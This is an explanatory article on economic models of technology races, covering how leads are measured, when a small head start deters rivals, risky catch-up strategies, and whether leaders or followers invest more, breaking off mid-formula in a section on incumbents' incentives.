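# Whether leads in technology races grow or erode

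## What it means for a lead to grow or erode

A technology race is a contest in which competitors, usually firms or countries, try to develop the same technology first or to stay at its forefront. At almost any moment, one of them is ahead. That lead may grow until the rivals are no longer a threat, or erode until one of them catches up with the leader and perhaps overtakes it.

How well the current standings predict the outcome depends on whether leads usually grow or erode. If small leads tend to grow, an early accident, such as a lucky experiment or a funding delay of a few months, can determine who wins years later, and anyone who wants to influence the result has to act near the start. If leads tend to erode, the current lead is a poor predictor of who will win.

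Economic theory has produced models in which leads grow and models in which they erode. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, observes that in many earlier models the race amounts to a short, intense battle at the outset, after which the winner completes the project under little pressure. His own examples differ from this pattern. In 1998 Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project to be the first to sequence the human genome. The Project brought its target date forward from 2005 to 2003 and sharply increased its pace. Celera had started as the underdog, but by Doraszelski's account it finished a draft in 2000 and beat the Project.

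### Three ways to measure a lead

Whether a lead is growing depends on what one measures. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of two countries that agree to pause advanced AI development, distinguishes three quantities that are conflated in everyday talk of "being ahead". The capability gap is the difference between leader and follower on some scale of performance at one moment. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped now. Computing the capability gap requires only current scores. The calendar lag also requires the leader's past scores, and the catch-up time requires a forecast of how fast the follower would advance once the leader had stopped.

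Whether a lead is growing can depend on how it is measured. Suppose two competitors each double their performance every year, and one is a year behind. The lag stays at one year and the leader's performance stays at twice the follower's, but the absolute gap in performance doubles every year.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Capability gap | Ratio | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 year |
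| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 year |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 year |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 year |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 2 | 1 year |

The capability gap doubles every year, while the lag in time and the ratio of the scores stay constant. On a logarithmic chart, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the two lines would run parallel. Both "growing" and "constant" describe the lead correctly, and which one to use depends on what performance is worth. The leader is pulling away if revenue rises in step with the raw score, but the lead is unchanged if customers care only whether a product is a year out of date.

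A lead can also grow in time while staying the same in points. Suppose two competitors each gain 10 points a year, and the follower is 20 points, and therefore two years, behind. If progress becomes harder and both slow to 5 points a year, the gap stays at 20 points, but the lag grows to four years within four years.

Catch-up time is the least intuitive of the three because it can differ from the lag even when both competitors are moving at the same speed. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. This is because the follower at first gets about four fifths of its progress from what the leader already knows, and that source runs out as the gap closes.

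The three measures change in different ways during Gan's pause. Both countries stop improving their AI systems, so the capability gap stays fixed. But their stocks of computing hardware keep growing, so a follower that secretly resumed work would advance faster the later it started. It would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the beginning of the pause, 8.61 months if it resumed after one year and 5.74 months after two. The calendar lag, taken literally, grows by a month for every month of the pause, from 6 months to 30. After two years, the lead has therefore stayed the same, roughly halved or grown fivefold, depending on the measure. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, not to estimate any country's position. The catch-up time would shrink with other inputs too, as long as the follower's research resources grow while both competitors' capabilities stay fixed.

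A lead can also erode without being lost. Gan shows that a leader who slows down never falls behind if it still moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. But the catch-up time can still shrink month after month, which leaves the leader less room for a mistake or a delay.

### Races with and without a finish line

Economists use "research race" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. In Doraszelski's definition, firms invest in research to make a discovery first. The winner receives a prize, often a patent, and the others receive a smaller prize or nothing. The gap in reward between first and second place makes this a race, so a firm that finishes a day late may lose almost everything even if its product is just as good.

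A patent race ends when one firm makes the discovery, so a lead can be defined by how close each firm is to that point. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) measures position by the expected time remaining until discovery, assuming that both firms bear the same costs. The firm with the shorter expected time is the favourite, but it can still lose, because discovery is partly a matter of luck and the firm with less accumulated knowledge may succeed first. An occasional win by the firm that is behind is therefore no evidence that leads erode in that race.

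Other contests have no end. Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, models two firms that innovate repeatedly, and defines the state of competition as the difference between the number of innovations each has introduced. A firm that is three innovations ahead has to keep working to stop its lead from shrinking.

How much a given rate of erosion matters depends on whether the contest has a finish line. A follower that starts six months behind and gains one month each year will draw level after six years and then take the lead if there is no finish line. But if a decisive discovery ends the contest after five years, the original leader takes the whole prize with one month of its lead left. A forecast about a technology race therefore needs to judge both whether the lead is growing or shrinking and whether anything will end the race. Real contests often combine the two forms, because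 each patent or product generation is a finish line but the rivalry continues afterwards.

### The memoryless race

In several of the best-known early models of research races, no firm can be ahead, which makes these models a useful baseline. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each of several identical firms pays a sum at the start and then finishes at a random date. The first to finish wins. The probability that a firm has finished by time *t* is 1 − e^(−*ht*), where *h* is the firm's hazard rate, meaning its chance of success per unit of time given that it has not succeeded yet. Spending more raises *h*. A firm's chance of eventually winning is its own hazard rate divided by the sum of all the firms' hazard rates.

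If one firm has a hazard rate of 0.2 a year and its only rival has 0.1, the first firm wins two times out of three, and the average wait for the first discovery is three years and four months. After five years without a discovery by either firm, the first firm's chance of winning is still two in three, and the average remaining wait is still three years and four months. Mathematicians call this distribution of waiting times memoryless, because the time already spent doesn't affect how much longer the wait will be.

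Lee and Wilde's 1980 reformulation, also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, adds a running cost that each firm pays until one succeeds, on top of the fixed cost at the start. This reverses one of Loury's conclusions, so that each firm spends more on research when it has more rivals, rather than less. The model is still memoryless, as Loury's was.

Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, let firms vary their effort from moment to moment. Firms accumulate knowledge, and a strategy may depend on how much each of them has. Reinganum assumes that every additional unit of knowledge is equally likely to be the one that brings success, so the chance of success in the next instant depends only on how fast a firm is learning now. In equilibrium, firms therefore disregard the accumulated stocks, and their effort varies only with the date. Reinganum points out that this result will not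 carry over to other probability distributions.

In a memoryless race, a firm is the favourite only while it works harder than its rival. If the rival matches its effort, the odds are even from then on, however little the rival did before. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore object that such a contest is not really a race, since no firm can ever pull ahead.

Doraszelski adds knowledge from past effort to the memoryless race. In his model, a firm's hazard rate is λ*u* + γ*z*^ψ, where *u* is its current effort, *z* is its stock of knowledge from past effort, λ and γ measure how much each contributes, and ψ governs how steeply the value of knowledge rises with the amount of it. Setting γ to zero gives back the memoryless race. When γ is above zero, past work raises the chance of success today, so the firm with the larger stock has a real lead.

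Most research has some memory. Researchers build on intermediate results, and in Doraszelski's example of a laboratory that grows bacterial cultures, experiments begun last month may still succeed next month even if the laboratory starts no new ones. The memoryless case is most accurate when a search resembles buying lottery tickets and a failed attempt teaches nothing about where to look next. Doraszelski also allows the stock of knowledge to depreciate, as happens when experienced staff leave, so a firm can lose part of its lead even if its rivals do nothing.

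### How long a lead lasts by luck alone

Unlike the memoryless race, a second benchmark keeps the score, but it gives neither side any advantage at the next step. Two competitors score on many tosses of a fair coin, one getting a point for each head and the other a point for each tail. An even split of the time in front is the least likely division, as the textbook chapter *Arc Sine Laws* on LibreTexts proves, and the most likely results are that a given side leads throughout or never leads. Most people instead expect the lead to change hands often and each side to spend about half the time in front.

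Under the arcsine law, the probability that a given side leads for at most a fraction *x* of a long game approaches (2/π) arcsin √*x*. The table in Ackelsberg (2018), *What is the Arcsine Law?*, gives 0.2048 for *x* = 0.1, so heads has about a 20.5% chance of leading at most a tenth of the time, with tails leading the rest, apart from ties. The reverse is equally likely, so one side or the other leads at least 90% of the time in about 41% of long games between perfectly matched opponents. By Ackelsberg's figures, one side leads at least 85% of the time in slightly more than half of all such games.

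Leads last this long because the gap in the score tends to widen, while each toss still changes it by only one point. The typical gap grows with the square root of the number of tosses, to about 10 points after 100 tosses and about 100 after 10,000. The formula in the lecture notes *Simple Random Walk* (Border, 2021) gives a chance of an exact tie of roughly 8% at the hundredth toss and 0.8% at the ten-thousandth. The notes also show that the chance of no tie in the second half of the game is one half, whatever the game's length. If two evenly matched firms competed for twenty years through a great many small, independent steps, there would be an even chance that one of them led without interruption for the last ten. The other firm would be certain to draw level eventually, but the average wait for that is infinite.

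Real contests can come close to this pattern. In professional basketball, the statistics of leads follow the arcsine law, according to work by Clauset, Kogan and Redner that Ackelsberg cites. Technology fits less neatly, because the 41% figure applies to two equal sides taking many equal, independent steps. The number would be different in a field with five competitors, or in one decided by three large breakthroughs. Still, a firm that has led for nine years out of ten may have a real advantage, or it may have had a good first year. A widening capability gap is also weak evidence of an advantage, since luck alone widens the gap in points.

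The size of each competitor's next advance is better evidence. A lead tends to grow if the leader makes larger advances from then on because it is in front, and it tends to erode if the competitor behind makes the larger ones. In the coin game, the lead has neither tendency and changes only by chance.

Four forces can affect whether a lead grows or erodes. Discouragement protects a lead when the follower gives up because it sees no prospect of becoming the favourite. In the extreme case, called epsilon-preemption, an arbitrarily small head start makes the follower give up unless it has a chance of leapfrogging, that is, of becoming the favourite without matching the leader's past work step by step. Effort can widen or narrow a lead while both competitors stay in the race, depending on which invests more. Compounding widens a lead when a competitor's progress speeds up its own further progress.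 Diffusion narrows a lead as the follower gains the leader's knowledge through publication, imitation, hiring, theft or use of the leader's products.

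## When a small lead makes the rival give up, and when the rival can overtake

Fudenberg and colleagues use three models to study how large a lead must be before the follower gives up. In the simplest model, a one-day head start is enough. If research proceeds in stages, or if firms can hide what they are doing, a follower close behind may stay in the race.

### Why the follower quits at nearly even odds

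In the simplest model, two identical firms compete for a patent. Each firm's hazard rate, its chance of making the discovery at a given moment if it hasn't already, depends only on its experience (the total time it has spent on research) and rises with it. Both firms work at the same fixed pace, so the late starter can't catch up in experience while the leader keeps working, though it may still make the discovery first by luck.

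The model also requires that a firm would expect a profit if it were the only one in the race, but that two firms would both expect a loss if they both carried on until one succeeded. It also requires that a firm that stops cannot come back.

Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth 12 and research costs 1 a year. A firm's hazard rate starts at zero and rises by about 0.016 with each year of experience. A lone firm then needs ten years on average to succeed and expects a profit of 2. If two equal firms compete, the first success comes after about seven years on average. Each firm pays about 7 for an even chance of winning 12, which is worth 6, so each expects to lose about 1.

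If one firm starts a month before the other, the follower quits at once, even though it would win 49.5% of the time if both stayed to the end.

We can see why by working backwards from late in the race. A firm with little experience pays 1 a year for a small chance of success, but that chance grows with experience. After enough work, a firm would profit from staying to the end even if its rival never gave up. With these numbers, the leader reaches that point about 13 months after the follower enters, and the follower reaches it about six weeks after the leader. During those six weeks, the leader is certain to stay, so the follower would lose money by continuing and has to leave.

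Just before that moment, the leader knows that the follower is about to quit. Holding on a little longer costs almost nothing compared with the gain from having the race to itself, so the leader stays. The follower can work this out too, so it does better to leave now than to pay for research it will soon abandon. The same reasoning applies to the moment before that, and so on back to the beginning. Economists call this backward induction. The follower therefore never does any research, and the leader proceeds as a monopolist.

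A head start of a day would work as well as one of a month, because all that matters is which firm reaches the point of no return first. The result is therefore called epsilon-preemption, after the mathematician's symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. Others had already found it in races without any luck, where the firm in front is bound to win if it keeps going. Fudenberg and colleagues showed that it also holds when the follower has a real chance of winning. The follower gives up because the two firms cannot both profit from the race, and both know which of them will have to leave.

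The follower might announce that it will stay in the race whatever happens. If it could bind itself to that, the leader would quit instead, and a less experienced firm could preempt a more experienced one. The model excludes such announcements by requiring that each firm still wants to carry out its plan when the time comes. Real competitors can sometimes bind themselves, for example by signing contracts they cannot cancel, and the order in which they started then matters less.

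Epsilon-preemption is also hard to observe. When it happens, outsiders see one firm working at an unhurried pace with no rival, and may not realise that there could have been a race. People write about races in which both sides fought to the end, so the famous races are ones where the follower had some reason to stay. They are therefore weak evidence that small leads seldom deter rivals.

### Luck in the early stages

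The follower's position improves when research has to proceed in stages. Fudenberg and colleagues consider a race in which a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work towards a patentable design. Everyone learns immediately when a firm completes the first stage. The firm with less experience may get lucky and complete it first, and it then becomes the favourite.

Suppose the prize is worth 20 and there are two stages. However long a firm has already worked on a stage, it expects to need two more years to finish it. The first stage costs 6 a year and the second costs 2 a year, so a lone firm expects to spend 16 and keep 4. If two firms both carried on until one had the patent, each would expect to lose 1, so the prize is too small for two firms to race profitably, as in the simplest model.

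Yet both firms enter. The first to complete the first stage expects to gain 16 if its rival quits, since the second stage costs 4 on average. The rival would have to pay 6 a year, for another two years on average, to reach a second stage worth only 8 to it, because the two firms would then share the chances of winning. It would expect to lose money by continuing, so it quits. At the start, each firm therefore has an even chance of a position worth 16 and expects to pay 6 before one of them reaches it, for an expected profit of 2. A firm that began slightly behind would expect slightly less than 2, so it would still compete.

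So one firm eventually preempts the other, but only after chance determines which. Dividing the race into stages does not always keep the follower in it. Fudenberg and colleagues also analyze a race in which a firm's hazard rate rises with experience during the first stage and is constant in the second. Depending on the costs and the size of the prize, the follower may quit at the start, compete until a certain date and then quit, or stay in unless the leader completes the first stage early.

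In this version, a lucky breakthrough is worth more to the follower the sooner it comes. If the follower makes the preliminary invention while the leader still has little first-stage experience, the leader gives up. If the leader's experience has passed a certain level, it is close enough to completing the stage that it carries on, and the follower must still compete for the patent even though it is now ahead.

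### Progress the leader cannot see

A follower can also catch up without luck if the leader learns too late what the follower is doing. In the third model, a firm wins by completing a fixed number of research steps. In each period it can do nothing, take one step or take two. A double step costs more than two single ones, so a firm without a rival would always take single steps. Each firm knows how many steps the other had completed by the end of the last period, but not what the other is doing in the current one. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has taken more steps in total gets the patent, and a coin toss settles a tie.

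Suppose the prize is worth 20, a single step costs 1 and a double step costs 3. If the firms are level with one step to go, both take a double step, because a firm that took a single step could lose to a rival that went past the finish. Each firm pays 3 for an even chance of winning 20, so its expected profit is 7.

When the leader has one step to go and the follower has two, each firm has to choose at random, because its rival could exploit a predictable choice. If the follower were sure to quit, the leader would take a single step to save money. But the follower could then take a double step, finish level, and get an even chance of winning 20 at a cost of 3. If the follower were sure to try this, the leader would also take a double step and win outright, and the follower would have spent its 3 for nothing.

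The probabilities make each firm indifferent between its two options. The leader takes a single step with probability 0.3, so the follower's double step brings in 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, which equals its cost. The follower quits with probability 0.8, so a single step gives the leader 0.8 × 19 + 0.2 × 9 = 17 on average, the same amount it would get for certain from a double step.

| Steps left (leader, follower) | What the leader does | What the follower does | Expected profits |
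|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (level) | Double step | Double step | 7 each |
| 1, 2 | Single step with probability 0.3, double step with probability 0.7 | Quits with probability 0.8, double step with probability 0.2 | Leader 17, follower 0 |
| 1, 3 | Single step | Quits | Leader 19, follower 0 |

A follower two or more steps behind quits at every distance from the finish that the model covers. Even its best effort would leave it at least one step behind in the next period, where it expects to earn nothing, so any money it spent would be lost.

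Even a follower only one step behind has poor prospects. It catches up only if it takes a double step in a period when the leader eases off, which happens 6% of the time. A coin toss then decides who gets the patent, so the follower wins 3% of such races. The possibility of being caught has a larger effect on the leader, which spends 3 instead of 1 most of the time to guard against it.

Firms that are level compete away most of the prize. Each expects to net 4 when both have three or four steps to go, and only 1 when both have five or six, because both pay to run at full speed all the way. A lone firm with six steps to go would expect to net 14. A larger prize prolongs the fight. If it doubles to 40, two level firms run at full speed from twelve steps out instead of six.

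When the leader has one step left and the follower has two, a larger prize does not raise the follower's expected effort, contrary to what Fudenberg and colleagues say. Raising the prize to 40 reduces how often the follower tries to catch up from 20% of the time to 10%. The leader has more to lose, so a smaller risk of a challenge is enough to keep it on its guard.

A follower can compete from further behind if its effort stays hidden for longer. In one period it can gain one step on a leader that goes slowly. If firms learn of each other's work twice as often, the follower can gain at most half a step before the leader finds out, so a follower that is a whole step behind quits at once. As the delay shrinks towards zero, so does the largest gap at which the follower will compete, and epsilon-preemption returns. A small lead can therefore be decisive even without the fixed pace of work assumed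 in the simplest model. The follower here can speed up, but this doesn't help if the leader sees it immediately and speeds up too.

Fast and accurate information about rivals thus protects the leading firm, while secrecy, such as keeping a finished AI model unreleased, helps a close race continue. Fudenberg and colleagues think the follower's expected profit could be positive rather than zero if discovery also involved enough luck and the delay were long enough.

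Secrecy also slows a different kind of preemption, in which a firm ends the race early for fear that its rival will do so first. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, study two firms that keep improving an invention until one of them files for a patent. If each can see the other's progress, both rush to file while their inventions are still worth little. If progress is private, neither knows how close the other is to filing, and both wait longer. As they wait, each firm grows more afraid of being beaten and becomes willing to settle for a less valuable invention.

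### When the rivals are not alike

In the models so far, the firms differ only in how much work they have done. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) also lets them differ in how much they value the prize, how patient they are and how efficiently they turn money into progress. Two firms take turns to move towards a finishing line, and each decides how much to spend on its turn. There is no luck, and both firms can see everything.

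Suppose that both firms are three steps from the finish and that covering a distance in one move costs the square of that distance. The prize is worth 10 to firm A and 6 to firm B. A could leap to the finish for 9 and still make a profit, but the same leap would cost B more than the prize is worth to it. If B tried to advance in smaller moves, A would leap at its next turn and B would have wasted its money. The threat of that leap keeps B from starting, so A can take three single steps instead, for a total of 3.

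Vickers (1985) works backwards from the finish in his thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure*, which contains his account of this joint model. Once the winner from the nearest positions is known, a firm is also safe further back if it can afford to reach one of its winning positions in a single move and its rival cannot do the same. If both can, whichever moves first wins. Repeating this step divides all possible pairs of distances from the finish into "safety zones" for each firm and "trigger zones" in which the first mover wins. When both firms are far enough from the finish, the prize is not worth the cost of reaching it for either of them.

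Under Vickers's conditions, as the time between moves shrinks, the trigger zones narrow to a line and it almost never matters who moves first. The position of the line shows how much distance a firm can make up for with other advantages. If progress rises with the square root of spending and the firms are equally patient, a firm that values the prize four times as highly as its rival can start almost twice as far from the finish and still make the rival quit. A firm that makes twice as much progress for the same money is in the same position as an otherwise equal firm at half the distance. Patience also helps, because a patient firm values a future prize more highly today.

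So the firm that is ahead in the technology may be the one that gives up. Vickers's example is a new product that an established firm could sell through its existing sales network, while a newcomer would have to build one. The established firm gains more from winning, and may also have more research experience and cheaper finance. Any of these advantages could deter the newcomer from competing, even if it had the better prototype.

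Vickers also considers a firm that only wants to stop its rival from winning. This firm has an advantage over a rival that values success just as highly. A firm that wants the patent must keep enough money in reserve to finish developing the technology, but a blocker can stop as soon as it is close enough to finishing to make its threat credible. If the blocker prevails, both firms stop spending and nobody develops the technology.

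Vickers acknowledges that the results are this stark partly because each firm knows everything about the other and about the rest of the race. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) added luck to the race. The firms then compete in how hard they work, and the leader works harder than the follower.

### Gambling to catch up

In all of these models, a firm chooses how much research to do, if any, but not what kind. Real followers can also try something riskier. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a race in which each firm can make steady progress or choose a risky approach that may move it forwards or backwards. In this race, only the firm in front can make the final discovery, and a firm that quits cannot return.

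Liu finds that a follower takes the risky approach for as long as it stays in the race, however poor the average return, and quits if it falls too far behind. If it played safe, the leader could do the same, and the gap would never change. The follower would then keep paying until the leader won. The risky approach at least gives it a chance of getting ahead.

How far behind the follower can fall before it quits depends on the size of the prize and on how widely the results of the risky approach vary. Suppose the leader has a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, the discount rate is 5% and the prize is worth 20 years of research costs. The risky approach is no better on average than the safe one, and its results after a year have a standard deviation of one year's safe progress. Solving Liu's equations with these numbers shows that the follower stays in until it is about two years of safe progress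 behind. Doubling the prize extends this to about three years, and halving the standard deviation cuts it to one. If the risky approach's results did not vary, the follower would quit as soon as it fell behind, as in epsilon-preemption.

The leader sometimes gambles too. If the risky approach is slightly better on average than the safe one, the leader still avoids it while the follower is close behind, because it could lose its lead. But the leader may take the risk when the follower is about to quit, because a lucky result would drive the follower out for good and an unlucky one would still leave the leader well ahead.

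Followers' tendency to take more risk does not depend on Liu's particular assumptions. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* finds it in a model with two stages of innovation, and Cabral's *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (2003) gives sufficient conditions for it in races that never end. Cabral and Anderson, in *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*, find it among patient players whose choices affect only how variable their progress is. They also give a condition under which both players take risks while neither is far ahead, so one of them soon becomes dominant.

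But gambling can also worsen the follower's position on average. An earlier paper, *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000), models two firms that have fixed research budgets and choose between two paths. If they choose the same path, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same. A firm that is well ahead therefore tries to copy its rival, while the follower tries to be different. Since the leader favours the more promising path, the follower ends up more often on the less promising one.

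Suppose the better path succeeds 50% of the time and the other 48%. If the leader takes the better path and the follower takes the worse one, the follower gains a step with probability 0.24 and loses a step with probability 0.26. The follower falls slightly further behind on average, but it has a chance to catch up, which it would not have on the leader's path. Cabral proves the result only for paths that are nearly equal and, in the main version, for a leader that is far ahead. If one path is much better, both firms take it. Cabral guesses that a leader that could see the follower's choice before making its own would widen its lead further.

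A follower may also have a practical reason to leave the usual path, because it often has to master what the leader already knows before it can improve on it. *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) models two firms that compete to offer the best version of a product. The follower can take a standard approach, which costs more as the gap grows, or a "crazy" one, which is less likely to succeed but doesn't use the leader's knowledge and costs the same however far behind the follower is. A single success with either approach puts the follower ahead.

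If only the standard approach is available, the follower works less the further it falls behind, and eventually stops. If the alternative is also available, the follower switches to it once the gap is large enough. After that, its effort no longer depends on the gap, so the leader cannot discourage it by pulling further away. In Andrews's simulations, making the alternative cheaper reduces both firms' effort when the gap is small, because the follower loses less by falling behind and the leader gains less by getting far ahead.

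Andrews illustrates the switch with the search for materials that superconduct, or carry electricity without resistance, at higher temperatures. In the mid-1980s most specialists expected progress to come from organic compounds. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, who worked at an IBM laboratory in Zurich and were not experts in organics, instead tried a family of metal oxides called perovskites. They found superconductivity at 30 kelvin, far above the previous record. By Andrews's account, catching up with the specialists would have taken so much effort that trying an unlikely idea became the easier choice. The case shows that such a gamble can succeed, but it was picked out after it had succeeded, so it isn't evidence of how often such gambles fail.

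### When a small lead is decisive

Epsilon-preemption requires each firm to know a good deal about the other. In the simplest model, the follower quits because it can calculate when the leader will refuse to leave, which requires knowing the leader's costs and how much the leader values the prize. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that this assumption is no longer reasonable once firms may differ in efficiency. Two firms that are unsure of each other's strength may both start, and the less efficient or less motivated one drops out as the race goes on. How long a rival takes to quit may then be better evidence of the firms' strength than of the size of the initial lead.

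A head start therefore decides the race regardless of its size only if a demanding set of conditions holds. The table lists these conditions for a race between two firms, along with the likely effect if one condition fails while the others hold. A follower that stays in the race may still be unlikely to win, as the 3% chance in the hidden-progress example shows.

| Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|
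| The first to finish takes nearly the whole prize | Second place may pay well enough to keep the follower working |
| The race is profitable for one firm but not for two | Both can afford to continue, and a lead only shifts the odds |
| Past work raises the chance of success today | Neither firm can be ahead, as in the memoryless race |
| A leader that keeps working stays the favourite | A lucky breakthrough, a gamble or a different approach can put the follower in front |
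| The leader sees the follower's progress quickly and can respond | A follower that is close behind can draw level unnoticed |
| The leader is not at a disadvantage in motivation, efficiency or patience | The firm that is ahead may be the one that quits |
| Each firm knows the other's costs and what the prize is worth to it | Both may start, and the weaker one leaves later |
| Neither firm can bind itself to continue | A follower that commits itself first can drive the leader out |

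## Whether the leader or the follower works harder

When both firms stay in the race, economists call the pattern increasing dominance if the leader invests more, which tends to widen the gap, and action-reaction if the follower does, which tends to narrow it. A firm raises its effort until a little more would cost as much as it is expected to bring in, so the firm with more to gain from its next success usually works harder. Models differ on which firm that is, largely because they differ in what the follower would gain from its next success.

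### Why the leader invests more in a staged race

Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, studied a patent race with two stages of equal difficulty, such as research and development. Both firms know at once when either of them completes the first stage. At every moment, each firm chooses its hazard rate *p* and pays a running cost *c*(*p*). This cost rises more and more steeply, because a laboratory has only so many promising ideas and talented researchers. A firm's best effort satisfies

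*c*′(*p*) = value of its position after a success − value of its position now.

Suppose the patent is worth 100, the discount rate is 10% a year, and a hazard rate of *p* costs 50*p*² a year. Solving Grossman and Shapiro's equations with these numbers gives the following results.

| Situation | Firm | Value of position | Gain from next success | Hazard rate per year | Spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
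| Neither has finished stage one | Each | 18 | 35 | 0.35 | 6 |
| One has finished stage one | Leader | 53 | 47 | 0.47 | 11 |
| One has finished stage one | Follower | 5 | 25 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Both have finished stage one | Each | 30 | 70 | 0.70 | 24 |

The leader wins the patent with its next success, while the follower only draws level, a position worth 30. The leader therefore has almost twice as much to gain as the follower and spends more than three times as much.

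In this example, the follower catches up 35% of the time and then has an even chance of winning, so it wins the patent in 17% of races. If both firms worked equally hard after the first breakthrough, the follower would win 25%. Its lower effort therefore reduces its chance of winning by nearly a third, and the rest of its disadvantage comes from having one more stage to complete.

Both firms work hardest when they are level in the final stage. When the follower catches up, the value of the leader's position drops from 53 to 30, so the leader would now gain 70 from winning instead of 47. The follower is now also one success away from the patent. Each firm's effort also makes the other work harder, because a harder-working rival lowers the value of a firm's position and so raises its gain from winning. If the follower had quit instead of catching up, the leader would have reduced its effort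 to a hazard rate of 0.36.

In Harris and Vickers's 1987 model with luck, the leader also works harder than the follower, and efforts again rise as the gap narrows. Their main model describes the state of the race with a single number. In a second model, which uses two numbers, the results hold only under certain conditions.

It is less certain that a firm speeds up when it takes the lead. Being closer to the prize makes it work harder, as long as it prefers to have money sooner, but a discouraged rival is less of a threat, which makes it ease off. Grossman and Shapiro ran simulations with a wide range of prizes, costs and discount rates. The leader sped up in most cases where the follower stayed in the race. The follower never sped up in the simulations, although they constructed an example, with only two levels of effort, in which it would. If staying active is expensive, the follower may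 also quit, since drawing level is always worth less than half the prize.

### Why stored knowledge lets the leader relax

In a staged race, the follower cannot win until it has completed the stage that the leader has already finished. In Doraszelski's model, either firm can make the discovery at any moment, and the follower often works harder. A firm's stock of knowledge *z* grows with its current effort *u* and depreciates at a rate δ:

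d*z*/d*t* = *u* − δ*z*.

Its hazard rate, as described earlier, is λ*u* + γ*z*^ψ. If effort costs *u*^η/η, with η above 1, the best effort is

*u* = [λ(*P* − *V*) + ∂*V*/∂*z*]^(1/(η−1)),

where *P* is the value of the patent and *V* is the value of the firm's present position. The first term in the brackets is the return to effort through the chance of an immediate discovery. The second is the value of the knowledge that the effort adds for later.

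Suppose the patent is worth 100, the leader's position is worth 60 and the follower's is worth 20. An immediate discovery would be worth an extra 40 to the leader and an extra 80 to the follower. The follower has more to gain here, unlike in the staged race, because its next success would win the whole prize.

The leader also usually gains less from further knowledge. Doraszelski gives the example of a laboratory with experiments still running. Suppose each experiment has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others. Starting a second experiment raises the chance of at least one success from 10% to 19%, but starting an eleventh raises it only from 65% to 69%. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect: a firm's past work continues to give it a chance of winning, so it can do less now.

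The follower can work harder and still be more likely to lose. In one simulation with ψ = 1, the leader starts with 1.5 times the knowledge that each firm would eventually settle at, and the follower starts with none. The follower works harder than the leader throughout, but has only a 28% chance of making the discovery first. If the discovery comes almost at once, the chance that the follower made it is 14%. The leader relaxes because it loses little by doing so.

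The result can reverse when knowledge has increasing returns, which happens when ψ is above 1. With ψ = 2, raising the stock from one unit to two adds 3γ to the hazard rate, while raising it from three to four adds 7γ. The leader can then gain more from the next unit than a follower who knows very little. In Doraszelski's main example of this kind, the follower invests less than the leader early on but more once both firms have accumulated enough knowledge.

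Doraszelski solved the model for 1,458 combinations of parameters, half with ψ = 1 and half with ψ = 2, and set aside a few percent that had numerical problems. With ψ = 1, the follower invested more than the leader at every position he checked. With ψ = 2, the follower did so at every position in only 13% of cases. The knowledge gap still narrowed at every position in 68% of the cases with ψ = 2, partly because a larger stock of knowledge loses more to depreciation.

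The result also depends on the assumption that past knowledge adds to current effort, so a firm with enough knowledge could win without further work. If the two multiplied each other instead, knowledge would be useless without further effort. Doraszelski expects that this could give the leader more incentive to work than the follower and shift the pattern towards increasing dominance. Which firm works harder therefore depends partly on whether past work replaces current work, as experiments already under way do, or makes it more productive, as better laboratory equipment does.

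### Profits the leader already has

A leader that already sells a product also has existing profits to consider. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that these profits can lead a monopolist to outspend a more efficient challenger to get a patent first.

Suppose a monopolist earns 10 a year. If a rival patents a competing product and enters the market, each firm will earn 3 a year. Keeping the rival out is therefore worth 10 − 3 = 7 to the incumbent, while entry is worth 3 to the rival. If the patent goes to whichever firm is willing to spend more, the incumbent gets it, even if it never uses the new product. This is called the efficiency effect, and it arises whenever a monopolist earns more than two competitors would together, here 10 against 6. The incumbent would win even if it needed twice as much money as the rival to make the same progress, because matching the rival's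 3 would cost it 6, which is still less than 7.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that this result depends on patents never being sold. If the rival wins the patent, it can sell it to the incumbent for between 3 and 7 a year. If they agree on 5, winning the race is worth 5 to the rival, which gets the payment, and 5 to the incumbent, which avoids making it. The incumbent no longer has an extra incentive, so the more efficient firm wins. The monopoly still survives in this example, because the incumbent buys the patent.

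The incumbent's incentive also changes when the date of discovery is uncertain. In the bidding contest, the rival is sure to enter unless the incumbent stops it, but in an uncertain race the incumbent keeps earning 10 until the rival succeeds, which may take a long time. Suppose the discount rate is 10% and the rival will take ten years on average to succeed. Avoiding a loss of 7 a year that starts when the rival succeeds is worth as much as 3.5 a year starting now, so the incumbent still has more to gain from an immediate discovery than the rival does. If the rival will take forty years on average, avoiding the loss is worth only 1.4 a year, and the rival has the stronger incentive.

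The incumbent is at its greatest disadvantage when the new product would make the old one worthless. Suppose whoever patents the new product will earn 12 a year from it. The rival would go from nothing to 12, but the incumbent would only go from 10 to 12, because the new profits would replace the ones it already has. This is the replacement effect. Etro (2004), in *Innovation by Leaders*, expresses it by comparing what the two kinds of firm expect to earn from the race:

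Challenger: (*hV* − *z*)/(*r* + *H*) − *F*

Incumbent: (*hV* + π − *z*)/(*r* + *H*) − *F*
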